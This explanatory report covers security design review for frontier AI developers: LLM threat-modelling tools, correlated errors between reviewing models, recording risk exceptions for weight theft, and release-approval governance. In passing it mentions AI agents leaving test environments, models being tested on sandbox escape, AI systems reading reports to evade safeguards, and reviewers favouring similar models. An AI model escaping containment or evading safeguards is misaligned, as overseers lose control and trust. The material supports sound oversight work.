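*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tested how well tools find weaknesses from a design alone. It used two applications deliberately built with weaknesses for people to practise on. In the test, AzureGoat, a cloud system, had 7 known weaknesses, and VulnBank, an imitation bank, had 63, including 10 in its AI customer support.

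One tool was Microsoft's rule-based Threat Modeling Tool. The other was ThreMoLIA, which the researchers' own team had built and which ran on GPT-5. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions, but not the list of weaknesses. An expert then counted a weakness as covered if at least one threat on the tool's list described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

| | Microsoft's tool | ThreMoLIA |
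|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| VulnBank, from the data flow diagram | 35 of 63 | 46 of 63 |
| VulnBank, with some project documentation | – | 54 of 63 |
| VulnBank, with more documentation | – | 52 of 63 |
| VulnBank, last two results combined | – | 58 of 63 |

Microsoft's tool covered every weakness in session management, which keeps track of who has logged in, but none of the 10 in the AI customer support. ThreMoLIA's best versions covered all 10. Its best results add up to 65 of 70 weaknesses covered, compared with 39 for Microsoft's tool.

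These figures don't count false alarms, so a tool that listed every imaginable threat would score 100%. ThreMoLIA used a language model to remove threats that it had made up. Adamov and colleagues treated the rest as valid because, they argued, a system has no maximum number of valid threats. Even if that is true, a reviewer with two days needs to know whether the list has 80 entries or 800. GPT-5's training data may also have included both applications, although the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk.

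The comparison also lacks a human reviewer, and a fair human standard is hard to find. *Auspex* (2025) describes a threat-modelling assistant at JPMorgan Chase. Its developers evaluated it on eight real banking systems that the bank's experts had already modelled, but they could not treat the experts' threat models as the correct answers because the experts' practices were not standardized.

Two other studies tested narrower skills. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) had eight models sort threats into the STRIDE categories, in 52 configurations. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor big enough for reliable threat modelling. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two of the researchers graded models' reports on the security of software projects. GPT-5-mini met every criterion, while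 open-source models mostly fell below the minimum. The criteria included an overview of the architecture and the number of threats listed, where fewer than five was a failure, so a report could meet them and still miss the most important flaw.

There is better evidence on code, because companies keep records of real flaws and their fixes. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on past vulnerabilities at Airbnb. In 40 cases, the models reviewed the code change that had introduced a vulnerability. GPT-5.5 found the most, 57% (95% confidence interval 42% to 72%), after the researchers had improved the instructions. In another 49 cases, the models searched the code as it stood just before the fix, and Sonnet 4.6 found the most, 69% (56% to 81%). The intervals are wide because there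 were so few cases. Another language model judged whether each finding matched the known vulnerability, so its errors also affect the scores.

A tool that finds more than half of the vulnerabilities is worth running on every change. But even the best model missed 31% to 43% of them, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri left out the cases that most resemble design flaws. They excluded vulnerabilities that couldn't be fixed by changing application code, which would probably include an open network route between a test cluster and the weights. Their set of 40 code changes also excluded vulnerabilities that took several changes to create, although many design flaws arise this way, from parts that each look harmless. For instance, one change might add vulnerable code behind a switch, and a later one might turn the switch on.

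False alarms take up reviewers' time. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that reviewers took about 10 minutes on average to check one warning from a code analysis tool, but only about 3 with a language model's explanation. However, the models' recall was below the 90% that companies expect, so some manual review was still necessary.

Models used to filter out false alarms can also discard real flaws. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), AI reviewers tried to refute each suspected defect before it went any further. They unanimously rejected a real vulnerability in lcms2, a colour-management library, and the finding was kept only because a person overruled them.

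### When similar models design and review

A language model that reviews a design may miss the same flaws as a similar model that helped write it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often on the first set and 7 on the second. Choosing a reviewing model from another company therefore helps less than one might hope.

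Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. For yes-or-no answers it reduces to:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models judge whether designs are safe, and each judges 90% of them correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of the designs and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they instead agree on 94%, κ is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67, and both misjudge 7% of the designs. When one model misjudges a design, the other then judges it correctly only 30% of the time, compared with 90% if their errors were unrelated.

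Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A reviewing model might also be lenient towards designs by models like itself. This is an extrapolation, because neither study covered security reviews and both used mainly multiple-choice questions.

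Shared errors appear in other subjects too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

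A developer should therefore have a person review every serious weakness that any model reports, rather than let several models vote on whether a design is safe, because a lone objection may be correct. ThreMoLIA's results also support this, since two runs combined covered more weaknesses than either run alone. This approach produces more false alarms, and it does not catch flaws that every model misses.

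As with human reviewers, having different blind spots from the designer can matter more than skill. If a model misses 10% of the flaws in its own design, a second, equally good model whose misses correlate with the first one's at 0.67 would still leave about 7% of all the flaws undetected. A person who misses half of all flaws would leave 5% if her misses were unrelated to the first model's.

A second model can still help. At Airbnb, one family of models was better at working out how an attacker could exploit an anomaly, while the other read more files and found problems the first had missed. The risk is greatest when one model does every step, because a threat it leaves out of the threat model would probably go unnoticed in the design and the review too.

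Models can also attack a running system instead of criticizing its design. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxed environments, meant to contain models, among the company's safeguards during research. A developer could have its strongest models try to break out of one. A successful escape is hard to dispute, whereas someone has to judge whether a criticism of a design is right. A failed attempt proves less, because a different attacker might have succeeded.

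### Deferring to a passing result

A passed automated check can weaken the human review that goes with it. Suppose the reviewer of Design B receives a report showing 212 passed checks, including "No human access to weights". She has two days, so she spends them on the parts of the design with warnings and skips the evaluation service, which has none.

The evidence for this danger is indirect. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri cite a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues, in which developers with AI assistants introduced more security bugs and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those developers were writing code, not reviewing someone else's design. Goel and colleagues expect people to defer more to AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder to find, but they did not test this.

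The report should label the tick "No person has read permission on the three stores marked as holding weights", because that is all the rule established. The reviewer might then ask whether any programs have read permission, or whether a fourth store holds weights. The report should also list what the tools didn't check.

The reviewer should write her own list of threats and routes to the weights before she reads the results of the automated checks or meets the designers. After that, she can use the results to avoid repeating work, such as checking 10,000 permissions by hand.

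Planted flaws can also measure how much reviewers defer to automated tools. A company could plant a flaw that its tools miss, give one group of reviewers the design with the tool results and another group the design alone, and compare how many in each group find the flaw. It could also count how often reviewers find a serious flaw in a design that passed every automated check. If they find none in a year, either the tools are excellent or the reviewers have stopped looking, and the planted flaw would help show which.

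### Dividing the work

Each kind of review makes up for weaknesses in the other, which may be why the AI profile asks for both.

| Question | What the tool settles | What the person settles | Why both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the design meet its requirements? | Whether each requirement written as a rule holds, after every change | Whether the requirement covers what its author wanted to prevent | An unsafe design can pass an incomplete rule, and a person can't recheck every setting |
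| Who can copy the weights? | Every route that follows from the permissions in the design file | Which stores count as holding weights, and whether the file leaves anything out | People overlook long chains of access, and tools overlook whatever the file omits |
| Can the developer trust its data and model files? | Whether signatures match and whether a scan finds known malicious content | Whether to use data of unknown origin, and whether the signer had good grounds to approve the file | A genuine signature on a harmful file still matches |
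| Is the threat model complete? | Whether it includes the standard threats for each part; a language model can suggest more | Which suggestions are real, and which threats are specific to this company | Tools can cover more common threats than a person remembers, but similar models may share blind spots |
| Has the design changed since the review? | Exactly what changed | Whether the change creates a new risk | A small change can open a route to the weights |

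## How unresolved risks are recorded

Some findings from a design review will still be unresolved when the release date arrives. Suppose a company requires two people to approve every export of a model's weights from its main store. It plans to release a new model on March 1 and must first copy the weights to three clusters that will serve customers. On January 11, a reviewer reports that nobody has built the approval system. The engineers need until May 10 to finish it.

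### Ways to close a finding

This finding could end in five ways:

- The engineers fix the problem before March 1, and the reviewer confirms that the approval system works.
- The designers change the design. If the company served the model only from machines beside the main store, nobody would need to export the weights.
- Someone with authority waives the requirement for a stated period, which creates an exception.
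- Someone with authority accepts the risk of theft and lets the release go ahead.
- The company holds the release until the engineers have finished.

A single signature often covers both an exception to a rule and the acceptance of a risk, but these are separate decisions. An exception may add no risk. For example, a company that requires encryption for every data store might exempt one that holds only test questions it has already published. A company can also accept a risk without breaking any rule. The evaluation service in Design B passed its automated check even though forty people could use it to copy the weights. A manager who knew this and released the model anyway would have accepted a serious risk with no exception on file.

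Residual risk is whatever could still go wrong with the planned safeguards in place, whether or not anyone has written it down or decided to accept it. Two-person approval, for example, would leave some residual risk because two people could steal the weights together. Every release therefore involves accepting some risk, even if the reviewer has no open findings.

A postponed fix is the easiest of these to overlook, because moving a ticket from "before release" to "next version" looks like ordinary scheduling. A project manager who postpones the approval system this way has in effect accepted, for the whole company, the risk that one person could copy the weights before the system works. A company should treat any fix that slips past the release as an exception and a risk acceptance with an end date.

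Accepting a risk does not make the weights safer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) does not count acceptance as mitigation because it does not itself reduce harm.

### What the SSDF asks developers to write down

Under practice PW.1 of the SSDF, developers should justify any case in which "risk-based analysis" indicates that they should relax or waive a security requirement. The justification therefore has to come from an analysis of the risk. A launch date is not a sufficient reason for an exception because it does not show that the exception is safe enough.

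Task PW.1.2 covers the records. In the draft of version 1.2, Booth and colleagues give three examples:

1. Record the response to each risk, including how the developers will achieve any mitigation and why they approved any exception. Add the mitigations to the software's security requirements.
2. Keep records of design decisions, risk responses and approved exceptions for audits and maintenance throughout the software's life.
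3. Re-evaluate all approved exceptions periodically, and make changes as needed.

When a company grants an exception for an unresolved risk, recording the exception's conditions as security requirements is easy to skip but matters a lot. For example, a company might allow a release on condition that only two administrators can export the model's weights. If that condition appears only in the exception, a later engineer may give a third administrator permission without knowing about the limit. An automated check can test the condition after every change if it is also recorded as a security requirement.

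The examples don't cover who may approve an exception, how often to re-evaluate it, or when it ends, all of which a company needs to decide. The AI profile by Booth and colleagues doesn't fill these gaps. It adds nothing specific to AI for PW.1.2 and rates the task "Medium", one grade below the design review itself. That seems too low, because a finding has little value if nobody records it properly.

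The AI profile does have useful advice for when an accepted risk turns out badly. Booth and colleagues recommend that developers set criteria for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version, and suggest being prepared to stop using a model at any time. These measures work when a model misbehaves, but not when its weights are stolen, because the thief keeps the copy. An approver should therefore be stricter about theft risks than about risks the company can end by switching the model off.

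### The federal model

US federal agencies have a more formal procedure for their own information systems, set out in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), also known as SP 800-37. Its "Authorize" step ends with a decision on whether a system may operate. The previous revision combined responding to the risks, making the decision and reporting it in one task. The current revision separates them to highlight each one.

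At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the chief information officer decides whether the security and privacy risks of operating a system are acceptable. This follows control CA-6 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards. CA-6 requires an agency to assign each system a senior official, who must authorize the system before it starts operating. By authorizing it, the official explicitly accepts the remaining risk and becomes responsible and accountable for it.

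Before deciding, the official receives a package with the system's security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a "plan of action and milestones". Control CA-5 requires this last plan, which sets out how the agency will correct the weaknesses that assessors found and reduce known vulnerabilities. The agency must update it at intervals it chooses. If the plan was complete, an official who signs can't easily claim later that they weren't told about an open weakness.

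An AI company could copy most of this. In the invented case, the package would contain the storage design, the reviewer's report and a plan with dates for building the approval system. A named executive would read all three and decide. The plan alone wouldn't be enough, because CA-5 doesn't limit how long a weakness may stay in the plan, so a team could update it every month and postpone the date each time.

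The comparison is weaker on whose risk the official accepts. Under CA-6, this includes risk to individuals, other organizations and the nation, and NIST requires the official to be a federal employee. A company executive who accepts a risk of theft also exposes people outside the company, but has no public mandate to do so. An optional addition in the catalogue could help by requiring at least one of several approving officials to come from an outside organization. NIST says this may be necessary when outsiders have a stake in the decision. According to NIST, adding a second official from inside the organization also makes the decision more independent, although at an AI company both officials may want the launch to go ahead.

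### A full record of the decision

This is a record the company might write if it chose to release the model on March 1 without the approval system. All names and figures are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | The system for two-person approval of weight exports does not exist yet. Anyone with export permission can copy the complete weights alone. The reviewer reported this on January 11. |
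| Requirement | Two people must approve every export of the weights from the main store. |
| Threat | An administrator steals the weights, or an outsider or AI agent steals them through an administrator's account. |
| Interim safeguards | 1. The storage team has cut the number of administrators with export permission from six to two. No AI agent has it. 2. One of four security engineers, in rotation, must sign a request before each export. No technical barrier enforces this. 3. The network team limits exports to 200 megabits per second, so a full copy of 2 terabytes takes about 22 hours. 4. Every export alerts the security engineer on duty, who stops it if there is no signed request. In two unannounced tests, this took 14 and 38 minutes. 5. Export logs go to a separate system that the administrators cannot change. |
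| Remaining risk | A theft could succeed if the engineer on duty missed the alert, or if the thief obtained a signature under a false pretext. The head of storage puts the chance over ten weeks below 0.1%. The reviewer puts it between 0.1% and 2%. Neither has data to support the estimate. Nobody could undo a theft. |
| Options rejected | Hold the release for ten weeks: this would cost about $40 million. Serve the model from the main site only: the site has too few machines. Remove both administrators' export permission once the three copies exist: a failed cluster could then stay offline for up to a day longer. |
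| Reviewer's opinion | The safeguards depend heavily on one engineer's reaction, and both tests took place on weekday afternoons. The release is acceptable only if the company removes export permission after making the three copies. |
| Dissent | The reviewer disagrees with leaving the permission in place. The approver replies that a long outage soon after launch would harm customers, and that 22 hours is enough time to stop a theft. |
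| Decision | Exception granted and risk accepted from March 1. |
| Owner | Ruth Hale, head of storage, will build the approval system. Milestones: test version by April 5, full test by April 26, in use by May 10. |
| Approver | Paul Dunn, chief security officer. He has no responsibility for the launch date. |
| Expiry | May 10. If the approval system is not in use by then, both administrators lose export permission that day. |
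| Events that reopen the decision | An export without a signed request; a test that takes more than an hour to stop; export permission for any other person, program or AI agent; a more capable model in the same store; a milestone more than a week late. |

Some of the safeguards adapt measures that NIST lists for protecting logs. NIST suggests rotating the people who give the second approval, because two people who always approve each other's requests could collude more easily. It also suggests keeping logs on a separate system, because an administrator who can edit the record of his own exports could delete the evidence of a theft.

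The events that reopen the decision follow from what a company would have to monitor. NIST divides risk monitoring into checking whether safeguards work, whether people have put them in place, and whether the system or its surroundings have changed. The slow test, the unsigned export and the more capable model are examples of these checks, in that order. The late milestone also reopens the decision because Dunn accepted the risk for ten weeks, and a longer delay would mean a larger risk than he accepted.

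The administrators automatically lose their permission on the expiry date, so the storage team has to finish by then, do without exports, or ask Dunn for a new decision. If the exception expired but the administrators kept their permission, the company would still be running the same risk, now without approval.

### A weak record of the same decision

A busy company might instead write this:

> Two-person approval for weight export is partially implemented. Compensating controls are in place and residual risk is low. The launch committee has accepted the risk. Full implementation will follow in a future release.

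"Partially implemented" is misleading because the approval system doesn't exist, and the company uses only a signed form in its place. A reader can't tell what the other controls are, or that the company tested the most important one only twice. "Low" might mean one chance in 10,000 or one in 50, and no one is named as responsible for the estimate. The record also omits the reviewer's objection and the option she preferred.

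No single member of the launch committee is accountable for the decision. If somebody steals the weights, each member can say that the others knew more about storage. The record also sets no deadline for anyone to act, so an auditor who reads it a year later would find no missed deadline, even if the company still hasn't built the approval system.

A project manager could write the weak record in good faith after a meeting where everybody knew the details. But the people who need the record most, such as a new head of storage or an investigator after a theft, weren't at the meeting.

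A simple test is to give the record to an engineer who had no part in the decision and ask her who can copy the weights today, what would stop them, and what will change and on what date. She could answer from the long record but not from the short one. The company doesn't need the long form for every finding. A missing diagram label can be recorded in one line in the issue tracker, because a mistake about it would do little harm.

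### Judging a risk when its probability is poorly known

Dunn had two estimates that differed by a factor of 20 or more, and no data to choose between them. Ziosi and colleagues explain that established risk management standards call for setting the criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before anyone has identified or analysed particular risks. A company that sets its limit in the week before a launch will be tempted to choose one the launch can meet.

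Agreeing on criteria in advance doesn't provide a probability, though. Ziosi and colleagues write that there is no stable scientific consensus about the most capable AI models because the technology is changing so quickly. They also write that emerging safety practices for these models may undermine established risk management. They deliberately leave solutions to the people who have to make the decisions.

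One way to proceed is to calculate the probability at which releasing now and waiting would be equally costly:

break-even probability = cost of waiting / loss if the theft happens

Waiting ten weeks would cost the company $40 million. If a theft would cost it $2 billion, the break-even probability is 2%. Both estimates are at or below that figure, so the release looks acceptable when only the company's losses are counted. But a thief could also use the model to attack other people. If they would lose a further $8 billion, the total is $10 billion and the break-even probability falls to 0.4%. That is above the head of storage's estimate but in the middle of the reviewer's range, so the calculation no longer shows whether the release is acceptable.

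The two standards that Ziosi and colleagues draw on most define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harm, so a company can weigh the profits from launching without delay against the chance of a theft. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is about safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety guide, which seems right for an AI model whose theft could endanger the public, because the people harmed by a theft mostly don't share in the profits.

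Another standard of comparison, from *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), is whether a model adds meaningfully to the risk from AI systems and other tools that are already public, rather than whether it poses any risk at all. If anyone could download an equally capable model, stealing this one would add little risk. If the model is well ahead of anything public, the comparison gives no reason to discount the risk of theft. The answer can also change during a ten-week exception if a competitor publishes the weights of a similar model.

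It is often more productive to look for an option that makes sense across the whole range of estimates. For example, the reviewer wanted to remove export permission after the company had made the three copies. With that option, the company would lose at most a day's revenue, about $570,000, if a cluster failed. If the chance of such a failure in ten weeks is 10%, the expected cost is $57,000. Since a theft could cost $2 billion, the option is worth choosing if it lowers the probability of theft by at least 0.003 percentage points, or one chance in 35,000.

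Even at the reviewer's lowest estimate of 0.1%, removing the permission would have paid for itself if it prevented only about 3% of the risk. On these figures, Dunn made the wrong decision. His successor can at least see this from the full record, which includes the option he rejected, his reason and the reviewer's objection.

A company can also write requirements that don't depend on a probability. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". A comparable rule for weights is that no single person can copy them. A reviewer can check whether a design meets that rule without knowing how many employees are tempted to steal. Two-person approval was meant to enforce such a rule. After waiving that approval, the company had to estimate the probability of theft, which nobody knew.

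When an estimate is unavoidable, the record should show the disagreement. Averaging the two estimates into "about 0.5%" would suggest that someone had measured the risk. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to acknowledge uncertainty and put bounds on it where possible, because they consider false precision worse. They also want reports to include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, which here would be the reviewer's point that nobody had tested the alert at night.

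### How repeated exceptions make a danger seem normal

Suppose the approval system isn't ready on May 10. Nobody has stolen the weights, the administrators say they need export permission, and Dunn renews the exception for another ten weeks. He does this four times in all. By then the company has run the same risk for 50 weeks, and the lack of an incident has become the main argument for each renewal.

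That argument is much weaker than it feels. Say Dunn originally thought it equally likely that the chance of theft was 0.1% or 2% in each ten-week period. After five periods without a theft, the probability that he should give to the higher figure is:

0.98⁵ / (0.98⁵ + 0.999⁵) = 0.904 / (0.904 + 0.995) ≈ 48%

Almost a year without a theft has barely changed the probability that the higher figure is correct, which started at 50%. If that figure is correct, the company has run a total risk of nearly 10% in that time. If the company would discover only half of all thefts, the evidence is weaker still, and a year without a known theft lowers the probability only to about 49%.

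The circumstances usually change as well. The security engineers may get used to alerts from legitimate exports and stop checking each request carefully. Another team may build a tool that relies on one administrator exporting the weights alone, so the eventual fix takes more work. The store may receive a more capable model. Each renewal looks like a small decision because the approver compares it with the last ten weeks. He might have refused a 50-week exception in February, especially one that also covered the next model.

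The SSDF partly addresses this in PW.1.2, which includes periodic re-evaluation of exceptions. The draft of version 1.2 adds a task, PO.6.3, in which Booth and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing earlier decisions about vulnerabilities, particularly decisions to rely on another mitigation instead of updating the software. They also suggest measures to track the effect on customers over time. Relying on another mitigation is close to what happens in the invented case, where alerts and signed forms substitute for the missing system. But a company could follow the advice by renewing every exception and decision at a short quarterly meeting.

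A renewal should be harder to get than the original exception. The approver should reread the original finding and ask whether the company would accept the risk for the entire period, including the time already passed, if someone proposed it now. The owner should explain why the fix is late and supply new evidence about the safeguards, such as the results of a test run at three in the morning. After the second renewal, the decision could go to a more senior person who has not already defended the exception.

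The company should also review its exceptions together. A reviewer might find that six teams have each postponed controls on who can copy weights, each for a sensible reason. If a different person approved each exception, they could all have accepted gaps that an attacker might be able to combine, without knowing about the others. NIST notes that automated tools for tracking plans of action can help an organization identify weaknesses common to many systems. Such a tool could also list every exception by age and number of renewals, which would be hard to see from individual records.

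### What outsiders can see

Most outsiders will never read a record like this. Regulators may see parts of it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which applies only to developers that have signed it, companies have to document why they consider a model's risks acceptable. Delaney and colleagues describe three relevant measures:

| Measure | What the developer has to provide |
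|---|---|
| 7.1 | A description of how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it, including in the development, oversight or evaluation of other models |
| 7.2 | A detailed justification for why the systemic risks from the model are acceptable |
| 7.3 | A description of all security mitigations that the developer has implemented |

In the invented case, the European AI Office would therefore learn about the alerts and the limit on export speed. It might not learn about the missing approval system, because a list of implemented mitigations doesn't show what the company planned but failed to build. The company would most naturally mention that gap in its justification under measure 7.2, if it considered the gap important enough.

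California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also address risks from internal use. Delaney and colleagues explain that developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks and comply with that description, but the laws set no minimum standard for it. Developers must also review whether their mitigations are adequate when they decide to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They report on internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

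Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide to make these reports more informative and consistent across the three sets of rules. They recommend that a developer make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. It should discuss the means, motive and opportunity for harmful actions by the model itself and by employees. The missing approval system falls under opportunity. The report would include how many people have access at each level, how the company monitors them, and what prevents a theft.

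If the risk under any of these headings rises enough to undermine the safety case, the guide calls for an update within 14 days. Without such a rule, a ten-week exception could begin and end between two quarterly reports. Developers should also explain any evidence they leave out, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the company omitted it deliberately or forgot to assess it.

The guide covers only systems that pose a higher risk than any the developer has already released, which leaves an important gap for release decisions. The model in the invented case would normally be in scope in February, while it is the company's most capable internal system. After March 1 it is public, so it would probably drop out of scope just as the ten-week exception begins. This limit makes sense for the guide's own purpose, but anyone relying on internal-use reports to follow the company's security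 exceptions would miss this one.

### Candour and disclosure

If the full record were published, a thief would learn that two administrators can export the weights, that a signed form is the only second approval, and that the company has never tested its response at night. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that developers send details about insider threats to regulators in a separate confidential annex. They point out that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. They also warn that a misbehaving AI system might read the report and learn how to avoid the safeguards.

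The same concern applies inside the company, where hundreds of employees and AI agents may be able to search the issue tracker. The company could put only a short entry there and keep the full record where only the people responsible for the decision, the reviewer and the auditors can read it. For example, if the unresolved risk is that some administrators have too much access, this would keep those administrators from reading how long the engineer on duty took to respond.

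A company that never expects anyone to check its records can write weak ones, but publicity can also make them worse. If Hale knows that journalists or opposing lawyers may read her estimate, she has a reason to replace "below 0.1%, without data" with "low". The reviewer may tone down her objection for the same reason, or make it only in conversation. A company that wants candid records shouldn't plan to publish them in full, but it also can't expect the public to trust records that nobody outside has read.

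A regulator or outside auditor should be able to read the full record of an exception while it is open, when a challenge could still change the decision. They would need to be able to protect the record, because records collected from several companies would be very valuable to a thief. The public could get a regular count of open exceptions that affect the weights, along with the age of the oldest and the number the company has renewed. These figures would give an attacker little help but would show whether the company was closing its exceptions or accumulating them.

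The company could publish more once it has closed the gap. After the approval system has worked for a few months, knowing that it was missing in March is much less useful to a thief, and other developers could learn from how the company handled it. The published version should still include the dissent and mark each redaction. Anthropic has published reviews of its sabotage risk report that contained unresolved disagreements, but those mainly concerned the model's behaviour and revealed less about how to break in.

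## Who approves a release, and on what record

In the invented case of the missing approval system, Ruth Hale's team ran the storage, an independent reviewer reported a gap in it, and Paul Dunn released the model anyway. Hale's team was the builder, and Dunn was the approver. The builder designs and fixes the system. The reviewer reports whether the design meets its requirements and deals with its risks. The approver weighs that report against the company's other goals, such as revenue or keeping a promise to a customer, and is accountable for the result.

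### Why the approver should be a third person

If Hale had approved the release, she would have been excusing her own team's delay. The approval system was late because of her schedule, and holding the model for ten weeks would have drawn attention to that.

If Dunn had reviewed the storage himself, he would have had to write that one administrator could copy the weights and then explain why he released the model. A milder finding would have made his decision easier to defend. With a separate reviewer, the finding is on file before he decides.

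A small company may not have three suitable people. The least harmful option is then probably to have one person review the design and approve the release, provided that person isn't responsible for the launch date. That way, someone outside the project has at least examined the design.

### Blocking a release or only advising

An advisory reviewer reports her findings, but the approver may release the model regardless. A blocking reviewer has to agree before the model can be released. In the invented case, the reviewer wanted to remove the administrators' export permission once the company had made its three copies. She was right on the figures given there, and as a blocking reviewer she could have held up the release until the permission was removed.

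A reviewer's veto is mainly useful against deadline pressure. If her findings are only advisory, the release goes ahead on schedule unless a busy approver acts on them. If the release needs her signature, it waits until she signs. The veto also gives builders a reason to show her the design early, because an objection in the last week would be far more disruptive than one in the first month.

The first argument against a veto is that the reviewer has more to lose by approving a release than by blocking one. If somebody steals the weights, people will ask why she signed, but few outside the project will ever ask why she held up a sound release. In the invented case, counting the harm to the public, blocking the release would have been a mistake if the head of storage's estimate of the risk was correct, but right if the risk was as high as the reviewer's upper figure. A reviewer with a veto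 would have decided by her own estimate, which had no data behind it.

A veto can also make a reviewer more timid, because a serious finding would then stop a launch that hundreds of colleagues have worked on. An adviser can be blunt because someone else makes the decision. Builders who need a reviewer's signature will also ask her what she would accept, and she will gradually become one of the designers.

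Developers sometimes act on advice. Anthropic, for example, quickly fixed a weakness that METR had found in its monitoring. But that fix didn't delay a launch, so it is weak evidence of what developers do when following advice would delay one.

For irreversible harms, such as theft of the weights, the reviewer should probably be able to hold the release. Only a named senior person outside the project should be able to lift the hold, in writing and with reasons that the board can read. The reviewer can then object without being certain, because she can be overruled, and the approver can't proceed by ignoring her report. For minor problems, such as a missing diagram label, the reviewer's advice is enough.

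### How OpenAI decides on a release

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models, a Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The group is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

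OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two documents that the advisory group works from. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold that poses risks. A Safeguards Report covers the design of the protections and how OpenAI verified that they work. The group reviews both, assesses the residual risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The Safeguards Report is closer to a security design review, since it concerns what OpenAI has built around the model.

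The board committee can delay a release until the model meets certain safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch news report on the committee's change into an independent board committee. OpenAI therefore has an advisory group, a separate approver, and a committee above both that can block a release. How much this protects anyone depends on what the committee is told, because directors who hear only that the advisory group and the leadership agreed have little reason to use their power.

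OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI documents why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions match the entry in Dunn's record for events that reopen the decision.

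The framework is less clear about who decides. OpenAI writes that a model within acceptable risk "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but doesn't name an approver. It refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more on how it governs deployment. OpenAI also isn't required to get outside advice, though it "may solicit" it from independent evaluators and other experts.

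These rules may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### Where the reporting lines meet

Everyone in a company eventually reports to the chief executive, so it matters how far up the builder's and the reviewer's reporting lines meet. At OpenAI, they may meet below the chief executive. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* gives Amelia Glaese's title as vice president of research and safety. According to an unconfirmed account in the newsletter aidatumpoint, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, the safety teams report to Glaese, and she reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen.

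OpenAI describes a separate reporting line for safety below that level. In August 2026 it disputed a *Financial Times* report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. A spokesperson said the research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

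If both accounts are right, a safety reviewer at OpenAI has a different direct boss from the people who train the model, but the same vice president. On the car makers' scale, this would meet I2 but not I3. A leader over both groups hears about problems early and can move engineers between them. But she may also have to weigh the training schedule against a reviewer's objection before anyone outside her organization has heard it. The board committee matters more in such a structure because it is outside the research organization.

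### Safety cases

After AI agents left their test environments in several incidents in 2026, OpenAI tightened approval of training runs as well as releases. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a September 28 post, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for what it does.) Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

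*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that a safety case covers deployment in a given context, and that the practice comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

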